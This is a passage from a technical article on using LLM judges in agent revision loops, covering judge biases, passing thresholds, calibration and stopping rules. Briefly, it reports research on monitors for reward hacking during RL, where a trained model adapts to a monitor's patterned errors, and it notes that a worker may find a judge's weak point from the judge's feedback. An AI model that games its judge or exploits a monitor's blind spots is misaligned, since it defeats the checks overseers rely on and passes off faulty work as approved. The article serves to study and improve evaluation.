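Judges agree with experts much less when they score on a numerical scale. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' average scores for the Brazilian essays ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Every judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not notice the difference in severity. The human scores came from online correction platforms and are an imperfect standard. But the judges were also harsh on a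 second set of essays, in English, scored by two trained raters. The raters differed on average by about 1% of the score range, while all 11 judges tested scored lower than the raters, by 12% to 31% of the range.

LLM judges are too lenient in some settings. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, found that judges scored advice for rice farmers 1.4 to 2.3 points too high but ranked the rounds largely as the experts did. The direction of the error depends on the model and the task, so developers need to measure it on their own work before trusting a passing score.

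### Telling similar drafts apart

To find the best round, a judge has to notice small differences. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting one flaw in a copy of a research agent's work and leaving the rest unchanged. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so ties counted as failures. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 47.5% of final reports, 45.7% of flaws in reasoning and 54.5% of flaws in tool use. The failures may include ties as well as cases where the judge preferred the flawed copy, but a tie also gives a loop no basis for choosing between two rounds.

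The judge in Kim's loop shows the same weakness with drafts that a model had revised. Kim used a deterministic measure to compare each HTML table with the correct one, which the judge never saw. When two versions differed, the judge still gave them equal scores 49.1% of the time in one dataset and 37.5% in the other. Other judges tied less often, but their rankings had almost no relation to true quality, or a negative one, and changed when they scored the same versions again. Part of the problem was that the judge lacked information about the conventions used in the correct tables. The finding may not apply to tasks with a clearer standard.

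These results don't necessarily contradict the 94.7% accuracy on research reports, because the judges had different tasks. Peng and colleagues gave their judge a criterion that specified exactly what to look for. Wang, He and colleagues gave theirs broad headings such as relevance and faithfulness, so it had to find the flaw itself. This is another reason to prefer concrete criteria to vague ones.

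### What else moves the score

An LLM judge can give high scores to code that looks polished but has serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a program that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. It described the error handling as defensive, so it had detected that code but misinterpreted it.

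The judge made the opposite mistake in a contract review. An agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. These are selected cases from one developer's systems, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

Length is harder to separate from quality, partly because people also favour longer answers. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) note in *JudgeSense* that human voters in one chat dataset chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that agrees with those voters will also favour longer responses.

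LLM judges can be more lenient with their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of their own and others' work, using criteria that code could check. It compared how often each judge passed a criterion that the work had failed, for its own work and for that of unrelated models. On a set of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 1.8 times as high for its own work, GPT-OSS-120B's was 6 times as high and GPT-5's was 20 times as high. A few models showed no such preference.

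GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio of 20 compares two small error rates. The bias still matters for a loop like Anthropic's outcomes, where the worker and the judge run on the same model. The same bias appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, where GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100.

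Subasic and colleagues rewrote judge prompts in ways that people considered equivalent. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) fell from 0.89 for identical prompts to an average of 0.40 across the listed tasks and models, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when judges checked whether the supplied evidence supported an answer, and only 0.28 when they rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

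Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of rewording the prompt from ordinary noise. They showed each of 25 judges every item four times, twice under each of two wordings, and subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between wordings. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for ratings from 1 to 5 as for the next most sensitive task, which supports using pass-or-fail criteria.

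A judge can also react too little to a change in the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria but kept the answers the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it did in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The judges seem to have based many of these verdicts on a general impression of the answer.

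**Order of the output fields.** A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the score can only justify it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that moving the explanation ahead of the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 to 28 of 54 code repositories. The average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 on a five-point scale. The evidence is modest, because the original prompt had already matched 25 and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, but the change takes so little effort that it is still worth making.

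### What the remedies correct

Scoring one criterion at a time reduces the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences its scores on every criterion. Sunkavalli measured this effect as the leftover correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria. Giving each criterion its own call reduced that correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in six cheaper judges. Peng and colleagues found that putting four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's accuracy on coding work, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed, so the charging brief might not need 12 separate calls.

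Scoring a report in sections also helps judges find flaws. In tests by Wang, He and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.4's success at detecting planted flaws from 38% to 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. Judges that saw the whole report were better at noticing that it had drifted off topic, so a loop may need both methods. Dividing the text or the criteria does not remove self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found to be slightly stronger when the judge saw one criterion at a time.

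Rewriting the rubric has worked less well. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score limits and added checking steps failed to raise the code-review judge's agreement above its original level. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with people. Telling a judge to be strict also has unpredictable effects. In Peng and colleagues' tests on coding work, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that turning the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusting the scores afterwards made them less sensitive to wording, though this doesn't by itself make them correct.

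A reference answer gives the judge an external standard. A loop rarely has a complete one, because a finished market brief would make the loop unnecessary, but it can often have part of one. If the judge of the charging brief had known the date of the operator's latest quarterly report, it would probably have rejected the 2024 accounts. However, a judge may treat the reference as the only acceptable wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another contract case in which the agent flagged the right clause for a valid reason, but the judge failed it because the agent's explanation lacked the reference's key phrase.

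Human scores on a small sample can correct a judge's overall severity. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper judges in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adjusting its scores by its average error on 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%. The adjustment removed the judge's overall harshness but not its errors on individual essays, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Across the judges, ten human-scored essays were enough for most of the improvement in average error, so trying this remedy takes little human scoring.

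Repeated scoring removes only random noise. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) needed about 11 votes for a stable majority, but those judges were older models choosing between two answers of almost equal quality. Varying the prompt's wording between votes also averages out some of the judge's sensitivity to phrasing. Subasic and colleagues used the extra prompts selectively and got 86% of the benefit of five wordings at about twice the cost of a single score.

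A panel of different models can correct errors that one model makes every time. Among three of the strongest judges Peng and colleagues tested, the average overlap in mistakes was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, so a majority vote could remove many of the mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. But a panel can't correct an error that all its members share. Every judge was too harsh on the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, so their average was too harsh too.

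A stronger judge usually makes fewer mistakes on specific criteria. On research reports, Llama 3.1 8B was close to random guessing, while the best model reached 94.7%. In *Time to REFLECT*, asking for reasoning before the score helped the stronger judges grade final reports, but the results were mixed for records of an agent's steps. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the instruction-following test used by Pombal and colleagues. The models in these studies date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well find more flaws.

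Judge models may use the same scale differently. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000, moving it further from the human average. A loop with a fixed passing score would have become much stricter, even if the drafts were the same. The study covered five model changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with both the old and new models was usually enough to detect four of them, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

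## Where to set the passing score

How good a draft must be to reach a given score depends on the judge. A draft that gets 8 out of 10 from a harsh judge may be better than one that gets 10 from a lenient judge. To choose a passing score sensibly, a developer needs to know how often good drafts and bad drafts each reach it, and how many drafts the worker can submit.

### Defaults are conventions

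The evaluation loop in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, scores drafts from 1 to 10 and by default stops once a draft reaches 8. One of its examples allows five rounds. The documentation describes 7 as acceptable quality, 8 as good for most uses and 9 or more as high quality, but it gives no measurements to support these labels. The scores in its sample run are 6.0, 7.2 and 8.5. With a passing score of 7, that run would have ended a round earlier, and with 9 it would have continued. The scores alone are not enough to tell which draft was the first that was good enough for the task.

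*LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI* (Tzolov, 2025) describes each level of the four-point scale in its demonstration. A 3 means that the answer is mostly helpful but could still be improved, and a 4 means that it is excellent and addresses every concern. A developer who lowers the passing score from 4 to 3 therefore knowingly accepts answers that could be better. But the judge may not apply the levels as written, since it called the invented temperature in Paris an excellent response.

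A passing score that seems reasonable can end a loop too soon. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model asked a larger one yes-or-no questions to improve its own answer, and a judge ended the exchange once it rated the answer at least 7 out of 10. The judge gave answers high scores and accepted them after the first five questions, before the small model had received enough guidance.

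### What a threshold lets through

Let *q* be the probability that a draft is good, *s* the probability that the judge accepts a good draft, and *f* the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then *f* is the false accept rate and 1 − *s* is the false reject rate. The probability that a draft is good and passes is *qs*, and the probability that it is bad and passes is (1 − *q*)*f*. Therefore:

```
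share of accepted drafts that are good = qs / (qs + (1 - q)f)
```

Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. It accepts 27 good drafts and 14 bad ones, so 66% of the accepted drafts are good. The result is sensitive to both the judge and the task:

| Good drafts (*q*) | Good drafts accepted (*s*) | Bad drafts accepted (*f*) | Accepted drafts that are good |
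|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |

The judge is equally accurate in the first and last rows, but the worker rarely succeeds in the last row, so four out of five accepted drafts there are bad.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same result in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is good by *s*/*f*, which is 4.5 in the first row. A judge that accepts 90% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones has a ratio of 1, so its approval doesn't change the odds.

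Raising the passing score lowers *s* and *f* together. Suppose that moving it from 9 to 11 points for the charging brief cuts *f* from 20% to 5% but also cuts *s* from 90% to 60%. If 30% of drafts are good in every round and the cap is three rounds, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Passing score 9 | Passing score 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts a good brief | 52% | 43% |
| The judge accepts a bad brief | 27% | 8% |
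| The loop reaches its cap | 21% | 48% |

If a run that reaches the cap has no value, a passing score of 11 is better than 9 when the harm from a bad brief is more than about half the value of a good one. A team that would publish the brief without reading it should choose 11. Someone who wants a starting point and will check every figure might prefer 9.

The best threshold also depends on the cap on attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used data from a coding agent, with a second model's estimate of the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent had only one attempt, requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

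### Repeated looks at a task the worker cannot do

Suppose the rubric for the brief requires a figure that the operator has never published. No draft can be good, and the right outcome is for the loop to reach its cap. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts one of the bad drafts within *n* rounds, a false stop, is

```
1 - (1 - f)^n
```

| False accept rate (*f*) | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
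|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% |

Even a judge that catches 95% of bad drafts is more likely than not to accept a bad one within 20 rounds, the maximum that Anthropic's outcomes feature allows.

Independence is a strong assumption, because errors in different rounds can be positively or negatively correlated. Suppose the judge always misses one in five kinds of flaw and always catches the others, while the worker keeps repeating the same flaw. The probability of a false stop is then 20% whether the loop runs for one round or twenty.

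A worker that learns from rejections, by contrast, makes a wrong pass more likely. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) analyses candidates that can each handle only one of the possible test tasks. If there are 20 tasks and the tester draws one at random for each attempt, the probability of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64%, as in the table. If the tester keeps using the same task and never sees the same candidate twice, each rejection rules out one possibility, so a pass within 20 attempts is certain, even though the candidate that passes can still handle only one task in 20. After three attempts, the probabilities are 14% and 15%. An LLM judge usually explains its rejections, so a worker may find the judge's weak point much faster than by elimination.

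In practice, a loop receives a mixture of tasks, which makes late acceptances less trustworthy. Take the judge with *s* at 90% and *f* at 20%. Suppose the worker cannot do half of the tasks and gets half of its drafts right on the others. Of the drafts the judge accepts, 60% are good in round one, 50% in round two, 38% in round three and 18% in round five, because the loop has already finished most of the feasible tasks and the impossible ones remain. Useful feedback counteracts this decline by improving later drafts, so a developer has to measure whether late acceptances are better or worse than early ones.

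### What experiments with imperfect verifiers found

Most of the evidence comes from resampling, in which a model writes fresh solutions until one passes a verifier, such as a test suite or a judge. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger held-out set of tests to check whether the accepted solutions were correct. Wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests limited accuracy, no matter how many attempts a model made. For some weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

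Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false accept a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the attempts carried no penalty, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The formula above explains why. If the penalty for a false accept is *c* times the value of a good result, accepting a draft is worthwhile only when the share of accepted drafts that are good exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Hard problems stay unsolved the longest, and their accepted solutions are more often wrong, so the share of good solutions among those accepted from extra attempts eventually falls below this threshold.

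*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from an imperfect verifier also depends on how well the generator covers the good answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies how to select training examples. It calls a large sampling budget a "probability amplifier" for hard problems, because a wrong solution that rarely passes will eventually pass.

In Iyengar's results, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Both findings can be true because a weak model writes many more incorrect programs. If Vicuna solved 10% of the problems and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be correct and 97% of GPT-4o's. A better worker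 can therefore improve the accepted work even as its remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, tested something closer to an agent loop. Two small models each attempted 72 programming tasks and got one retry if a public check rejected the first answer. The retry was either a fresh attempt or a repair based on the error message. Of the answers that passed the public checks, 25 of 69 from the first model and 11 of 62 from the second later failed the final tests. The checks ran no example for 16 of the 40 Python problems, but they never rejected a correct answer. A wrong first answer that passed got no retry, so even perfect retries would have brought the models only to 76.4% and 87.5%. With the better kind of retry, they reached 59.7% and 63.9%. The first model lost 23.6 points to wrongly accepted first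 answers and 16.7 to unsuccessful retries, while the second lost 12.5 and 23.6 points respectively.

**Asking for a second verdict.** Requiring the judge to accept the same draft twice can help, but only if the second verdict rejects some of the bad drafts that the first accepted. If the judge's errors were independent, the requirement would turn an *s* of 90% into 81% and an *f* of 20% into 4%, and the share of accepted drafts that are good would rise from 66% to 90% in the first example. If the judge instead accepts the same fifth of bad drafts every time and rejects good drafts at random, the second verdict removes only good drafts, and the share falls to 63%.

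*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general rule, which replaces *s* and *f* with the average probabilities that every check accepts a good draft and a bad one, respectively. In an example from Han's *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), half of the answers are correct, the verifier misses 30% of errors on average, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five acceptances, 95.3% of the surviving answers are correct, whereas assuming independence would give 99.8%. The remaining errors are ones this verifier tends to miss, so Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence rather than adding more checks of the same kind.

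A panel of models may share errors too. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, with almost no effect on the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points. A developer can't tell in advance whether a majority vote will help, but a test on a labelled sample will show it.

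### Averages, required criteria and optional ones

A rubric with several criteria needs a rule for combining their scores. A weighted average lets high scores make up for low ones. If a judge gives the charging brief 9 out of 10 on eleven criteria and 1 on the twelfth because a quotation is invented, the unweighted average is 8.3, and the brief passes at PraisonAI's default of 8.

Adjusting the weights only partly solves this. A score of 1 on one criterion pulls an otherwise perfect draft below 8 only if that criterion carries more than 22% of the total weight. At most four criteria can carry that much, and the other eight would have to share the rest.

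An all-criteria rule fails a brief if the judge rejects it on any criterion, so even a low rate of false rejects matters. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the time on each criterion, and these errors are independent, a flawless brief passes all 12 with probability 0.97^12, or 69%. For it to pass 90% of the time, the error rate on each criterion would have to be below 0.9%. If the errors are not independent, Aksu's serial law puts the probability of passing at a 3% error rate between 64%, if the errors never coincide, and 97%, if they always do.

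Allowing one failure seems a natural compromise, but it is dangerous if any criterion can fail. Suppose the judge also misses a real fault 10% of the time:

| Rule | A flawless brief passes | A brief with one fatal fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 criteria | 69% | 7% |
| Any 11 of 12 | 95% | 74% |
| 8 required, plus 3 of 4 optional | 78% | 8% |

Under the second rule, the judge can detect the invented quotation, report it and still end the loop. If the required criteria include the fatal fault, the third rule recovers some of the flawless briefs at very little risk.

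A developer can decide whether a criterion is required by asking whether the reader would rather have no brief than one that fails it. By that test, quotations must support their claims. Separating hardware costs from installation costs probably isn't required, though the judge can still mention a missing split in its feedback. For criteria scored on a scale, the developer also needs to decide which scores are too low to pass, for example by setting a minimum for each criterion, as in Rajasekaran's coding system.

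Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Bounded Loops* that adding a check that must also pass can never raise the false accept rate or lower the false reject rate, however bad the new check is. If passing either check is enough, adding one can never lower the false accept rate or raise the false reject rate. Mastra offers both options. Scanlon (2026) explains in *Introducing Rubric Scorers for Mastra Agents* that the setting is `all` when every criterion should pass and `any` when one is enough. In the sample code, the setting appears next to a list of scorers, so it may combine whole rubrics rather than single criteria. Either way, `any` is a poor choice for ending a loop unless each alternative is sufficient by itself.

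### Calibrating the score on real drafts

The acceptance formula is useful only with measured values of *s* and *f*. Measuring them requires someone who knows the real requirement to label drafts as good or bad without seeing the judge's scores. These should include drafts from late rounds as well as first drafts. Late drafts have already been revised using the judge's feedback, so their remaining faults are more likely to be ones the judge misses.

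The bad drafts should come from the worker itself. Han notes that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that its own generator tends to make. Han cites a study of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

A false accept rate can be misleadingly low when it is measured on the same bad examples used to repair the checks, because the repairs fix only the failures those examples reveal. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested checks written in ordinary code. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged files, which put the upper limit on the false accept rate at 1.8%. The researchers then froze the checks and tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content. The checks accepted 14 of these 60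 files (23.3%), including a data processing agreement with all its headings and no text under them.

After collecting the labels, the developer splits the tasks into two parts, sets the passing score on one and tests it on the other. All drafts from one task must go into the same part, because they share much of their text and splitting them at random would make the test too easy. Iyengar calibrated on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. Across several benchmarks, the configurations chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

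The second part then gives an upper limit on the false accept rate. If the judge accepts none of *n* bad drafts, the exact 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 60 bad drafts, the limit is 4.9%. One false accept among the 60 raises it to 7.7%, and three raise it to 12.4%, although the observed rate is only 5%. Getting the limit down to 2% requires 149 bad drafts with no false accepts. These counts assume independent drafts, so five versions of one brief count as fewer than five drafts. If 30% of late drafts are bad, finding 60 bad ones requires labelling about 200.

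False rejects also need a figure, measured on the good drafts in the sample, because a judge that rejects everything has a perfect false accept rate. Developers may be less aware of false rejects. When Bhardwaj and colleagues read their own checks by hand, they found that the documentation had mentioned three of the four cases where a check was too lenient, but neither of the two where a check was too strict.

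Developers who keep adding labels and checking the result need a wider limit, because each check is another chance to stop when the result happens to look good. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' data, the limit was 6.6% for a single check and 19.2% for one that stays valid after any number of checks.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used an LLM judge to detect cheating while they trained a small model to write code, answer medical questions and write biographies. The judge rated each response from 0 to 10, and the researchers set each environment's cut-off separately to flag 5% of honest responses in validation data. They report that accurate calibration was hard without data from the environment itself.

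A false positive in this study is an honest response that the judge flags, which corresponds to a false reject in an agent loop. The 5% therefore limits false rejects, while the false accept rate depends on how well the judge separates the two groups. For a stopping rule, it usually makes more sense to set the false accept rate first and then see how many good drafts still pass.

Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance once the model had adapted. Simulated monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. The effect should be weaker over three rounds of revision than in training, which changes the model's weights and runs for hundreds of steps, but it is still a reason to test the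 whole loop as well as the judge.

One way to measure how often the loop stops falsely is to run it on tasks that the worker cannot do, such as a brief on an operator that publishes no accounts, and count the runs that end in acceptance. If none of 60 such runs ends in acceptance, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false stop rate is about 5% per run, without assuming that rounds are independent. To get the same assurance by testing single drafts, with a cap of three rounds, one would have to show that the false accept rate is below 1.7% per draft. That would take about 176 bad drafts, with the judge accepting none of them.

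### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Testing many thresholds on one set of labels and keeping the best tends to select one that did well by luck. Conformal risk control and related methods address this by using labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on a chosen error. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which applies such methods to the length of a model's reasoning, distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the expected error, while Learn-then-Test keeps the error below a target with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

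*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a procedure that would suit a 12-point rubric. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and calculates an upper limit on the error among the accepted outputs. If the limit is below the target, it moves to the next threshold down, and it stops at the first failure. The last threshold to succeed becomes the passing score. Because the order is fixed in advance, the guarantee needs no further correction for the number of thresholds tried.

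*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies these methods to a judge of factual answers. The judge rules only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case for a person. The basic guarantee holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, so the paper also reports a more cautious version that corrects for trying many pairs. The paper's error rate counts wrong passes and wrong failures together, so a developer who wants to control when a loop stops would have to apply the method to the passes alone.

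A guarantee may cover any of several error rates, so it is important to check which one. *Taming Variability* (2025) compares a fixed cut-off on a judge's score with a calibrated one, and its guarantee covers the harm from accepted bad outputs, averaged over all outputs. In the first example of this section, the judge accepts 20% of bad drafts, 34% of the accepted drafts are bad, and 14% of all drafts are both bad and accepted. Only the last figure would meet a guarantee of "at most 15% errors".

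When a large share of drafts is bad, any method must reject most drafts to guarantee that few of the accepted ones are bad. Kotte shows that if a share *μ* of all drafts is bad and the target is a share of at most *α* among accepted drafts, the system must reject at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of all drafts. With 70% bad drafts and a target of 10%, even a perfect judge must reject two thirds, so a loop that accepts more than a third has missed the target.

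The guarantees also depend on new drafts resembling the labelled ones. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another where the error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the promised error limit. Changing the worker can have a similar effect. Iyengar found that, with a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a larger share of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After the threshold was adjusted to pass 90% of each worker's correct answers, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. A new judge can shift the scale just as much, as the change of Claude version did in Sunkavalli's essays. A passing score therefore needs new labels whenever the worker, the judge or the kind of task changes.

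## Rules for stopping, and which draft to return

If no draft reaches the passing score, the designer has to choose another rule for ending the loop and decide which draft to return. Both choices depend on how revision changes quality from one round to the next.

### Quality over repeated rounds

Revision helps most when the worker knows what is wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics, and allowed five rounds. A judge, GPT-4.1, checked each answer against about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met them all. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pass rates were:

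| Feedback between rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| The full list of criteria | 29.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| The criteria the answer had failed | 29.5% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 92.3% | 94.7% |

Without feedback, the model gained less than two points. The list of criteria alone produced most of the possible improvement, so the model could often correct faults but had trouble finding them. When Lee and colleagues showed models only half of the criteria, the models fixed the faults they knew about and struggled with the rest. The final 94.7% probably overstates the improvement, because the feedback and the grades came from the same checklist.

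Papers from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about whether language models could correct themselves at all, but they mostly tested mathematics and code with models that are now obsolete. These newer results suggest that self-correction depends largely on the feedback a model gets, although models newer than those in *RefineBench* may find more of their own faults.

Gains usually come early. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which tested up to five passes, having a model revise its own answers stopped helping almost immediately. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) reports that quality levelled off after about three rounds while processing time kept growing. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied rice-farming advice, which experts scored highest in round three. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), refinement helped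 most where the first draft left the most room for improvement.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) used real software tests to measure how much each revision helped. A coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 GitHub issues. With Claude Sonnet, the three revisions raised a task's best score so far by an average of 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse. The gains shrank partly because the average includes tasks already solved, which can't improve further, and the unsolved tasks are harder.

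The paper also proves that gains must eventually shrink. If quality cannot exceed 1 and every round raises it, the total gain cannot exceed 1 minus the first draft's quality. But the proof doesn't show when the gains become negligible, and it doesn't apply if revisions can lower quality.

Extra rounds sometimes lower the quality of the output drastically. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran models for 12 rounds on 50 problems each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. Claude Sonnet 4 solved up to 90% of the coding problems in round one, but pass rates often fell close to zero by round four. After the first round, each model received only its previous output and a short instruction such as "Improve it", so it may have lost track of what the code was for.

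Mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 7% to 41% by round 12, and to about 82% when the instruction asked for more detail on each step. Another model did the grading, and 82% is surprisingly high for a small model on competition problems, so it is more credible that accuracy improved in later rounds than that it improved by this much.

A flat score can also hide changes in both directions. Between the second and third rounds of *RefineBench*, 19.1% of DeepSeek-R1's results went from correct to incorrect and 8.1% went from incorrect to correct, while the share of answers that met every criterion barely changed. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that revision can fail by corrupting correct content, ignoring the feedback, or fixing one fault and introducing another. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found a slower decline in programs that agents repeatedly extended.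 Instructions to avoid verbose code improved the first version but had little effect on the decline.

Two rates explain much of this variety. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, call them repair and damage: the probability that a revision fixes a bad draft and the probability that it breaks a good one. If every draft goes through another round,

```
new share of good drafts = good × (1 - break rate) + bad × fix rate
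```

If the fix rate and break rate stay constant, the share moves towards fix rate / (fix rate + break rate), so a loop improves if it starts below this level and gets worse if it starts above it.

In an ordinary loop on school mathematics problems, a small model's revisions corrected 42% of wrong answers and made 2% of right answers wrong. Five rounds raised accuracy from 74% to 87.5%. In an artificial stress test, Wu and colleagues then gave the model that made the revisions a corrupted copy of each problem. Its revisions corrected 32% of wrong answers but made 79% of right answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 70% to 11.6%.

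If the rates from the first revision had held, the ordinary loop would have reached about 94%, and the stress test would have levelled off near 29%. Both did worse, probably because the answers still wrong in later rounds were harder to fix. A developer who measures the fix rate only in the first round will therefore expect too much from later ones.

### What each rule tests

The basic loop stops at **the first draft to pass** and returns it. Besides the false accepts discussed earlier, this rule can fail when the judge wrongly rejects a good draft and the revision makes it worse. In one example from the stress test, the draft gave the correct answer, $75, but only four of eight verdicts accepted it. The revision changed the answer to $40, six of eight verdicts accepted that, and the loop stopped.

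A rule often called **patience** stops the loop when the score has not improved for *k* rounds. Noise in the judge's scores can make it stop too late. If the drafts are equally good and the judge's errors are independent, the second draft still has a 50% chance of scoring higher than the first, and the third has a 33% chance of setting a new best score. Noise can also make the rule stop too early, because one score per draft often misses a small improvement.

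A plateau may also be temporary. Yin, Liu and Qi's *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) studies loops that rewrite an agent's prompts or written skills and test each version on a fixed set of tasks. On a spreadsheet benchmark, accuracy was still rising in round 11.

Their stopping rule accumulates evidence over several rounds. For each task, it multiplies a running total by

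```
1 + λ × (ε - x)
```

Here *x* is 1 if the new version fixes the task, −1 if the version breaks it and 0 if the result is unchanged. ε is the smallest gain worth having, and λ (at most 0.5) sets how strongly each result counts. The total grows when new versions stop bringing worthwhile gains, and the loop ends when the total reaches 20. Because early successes would hold the total down, the method starts a new total in every round and uses the largest one.

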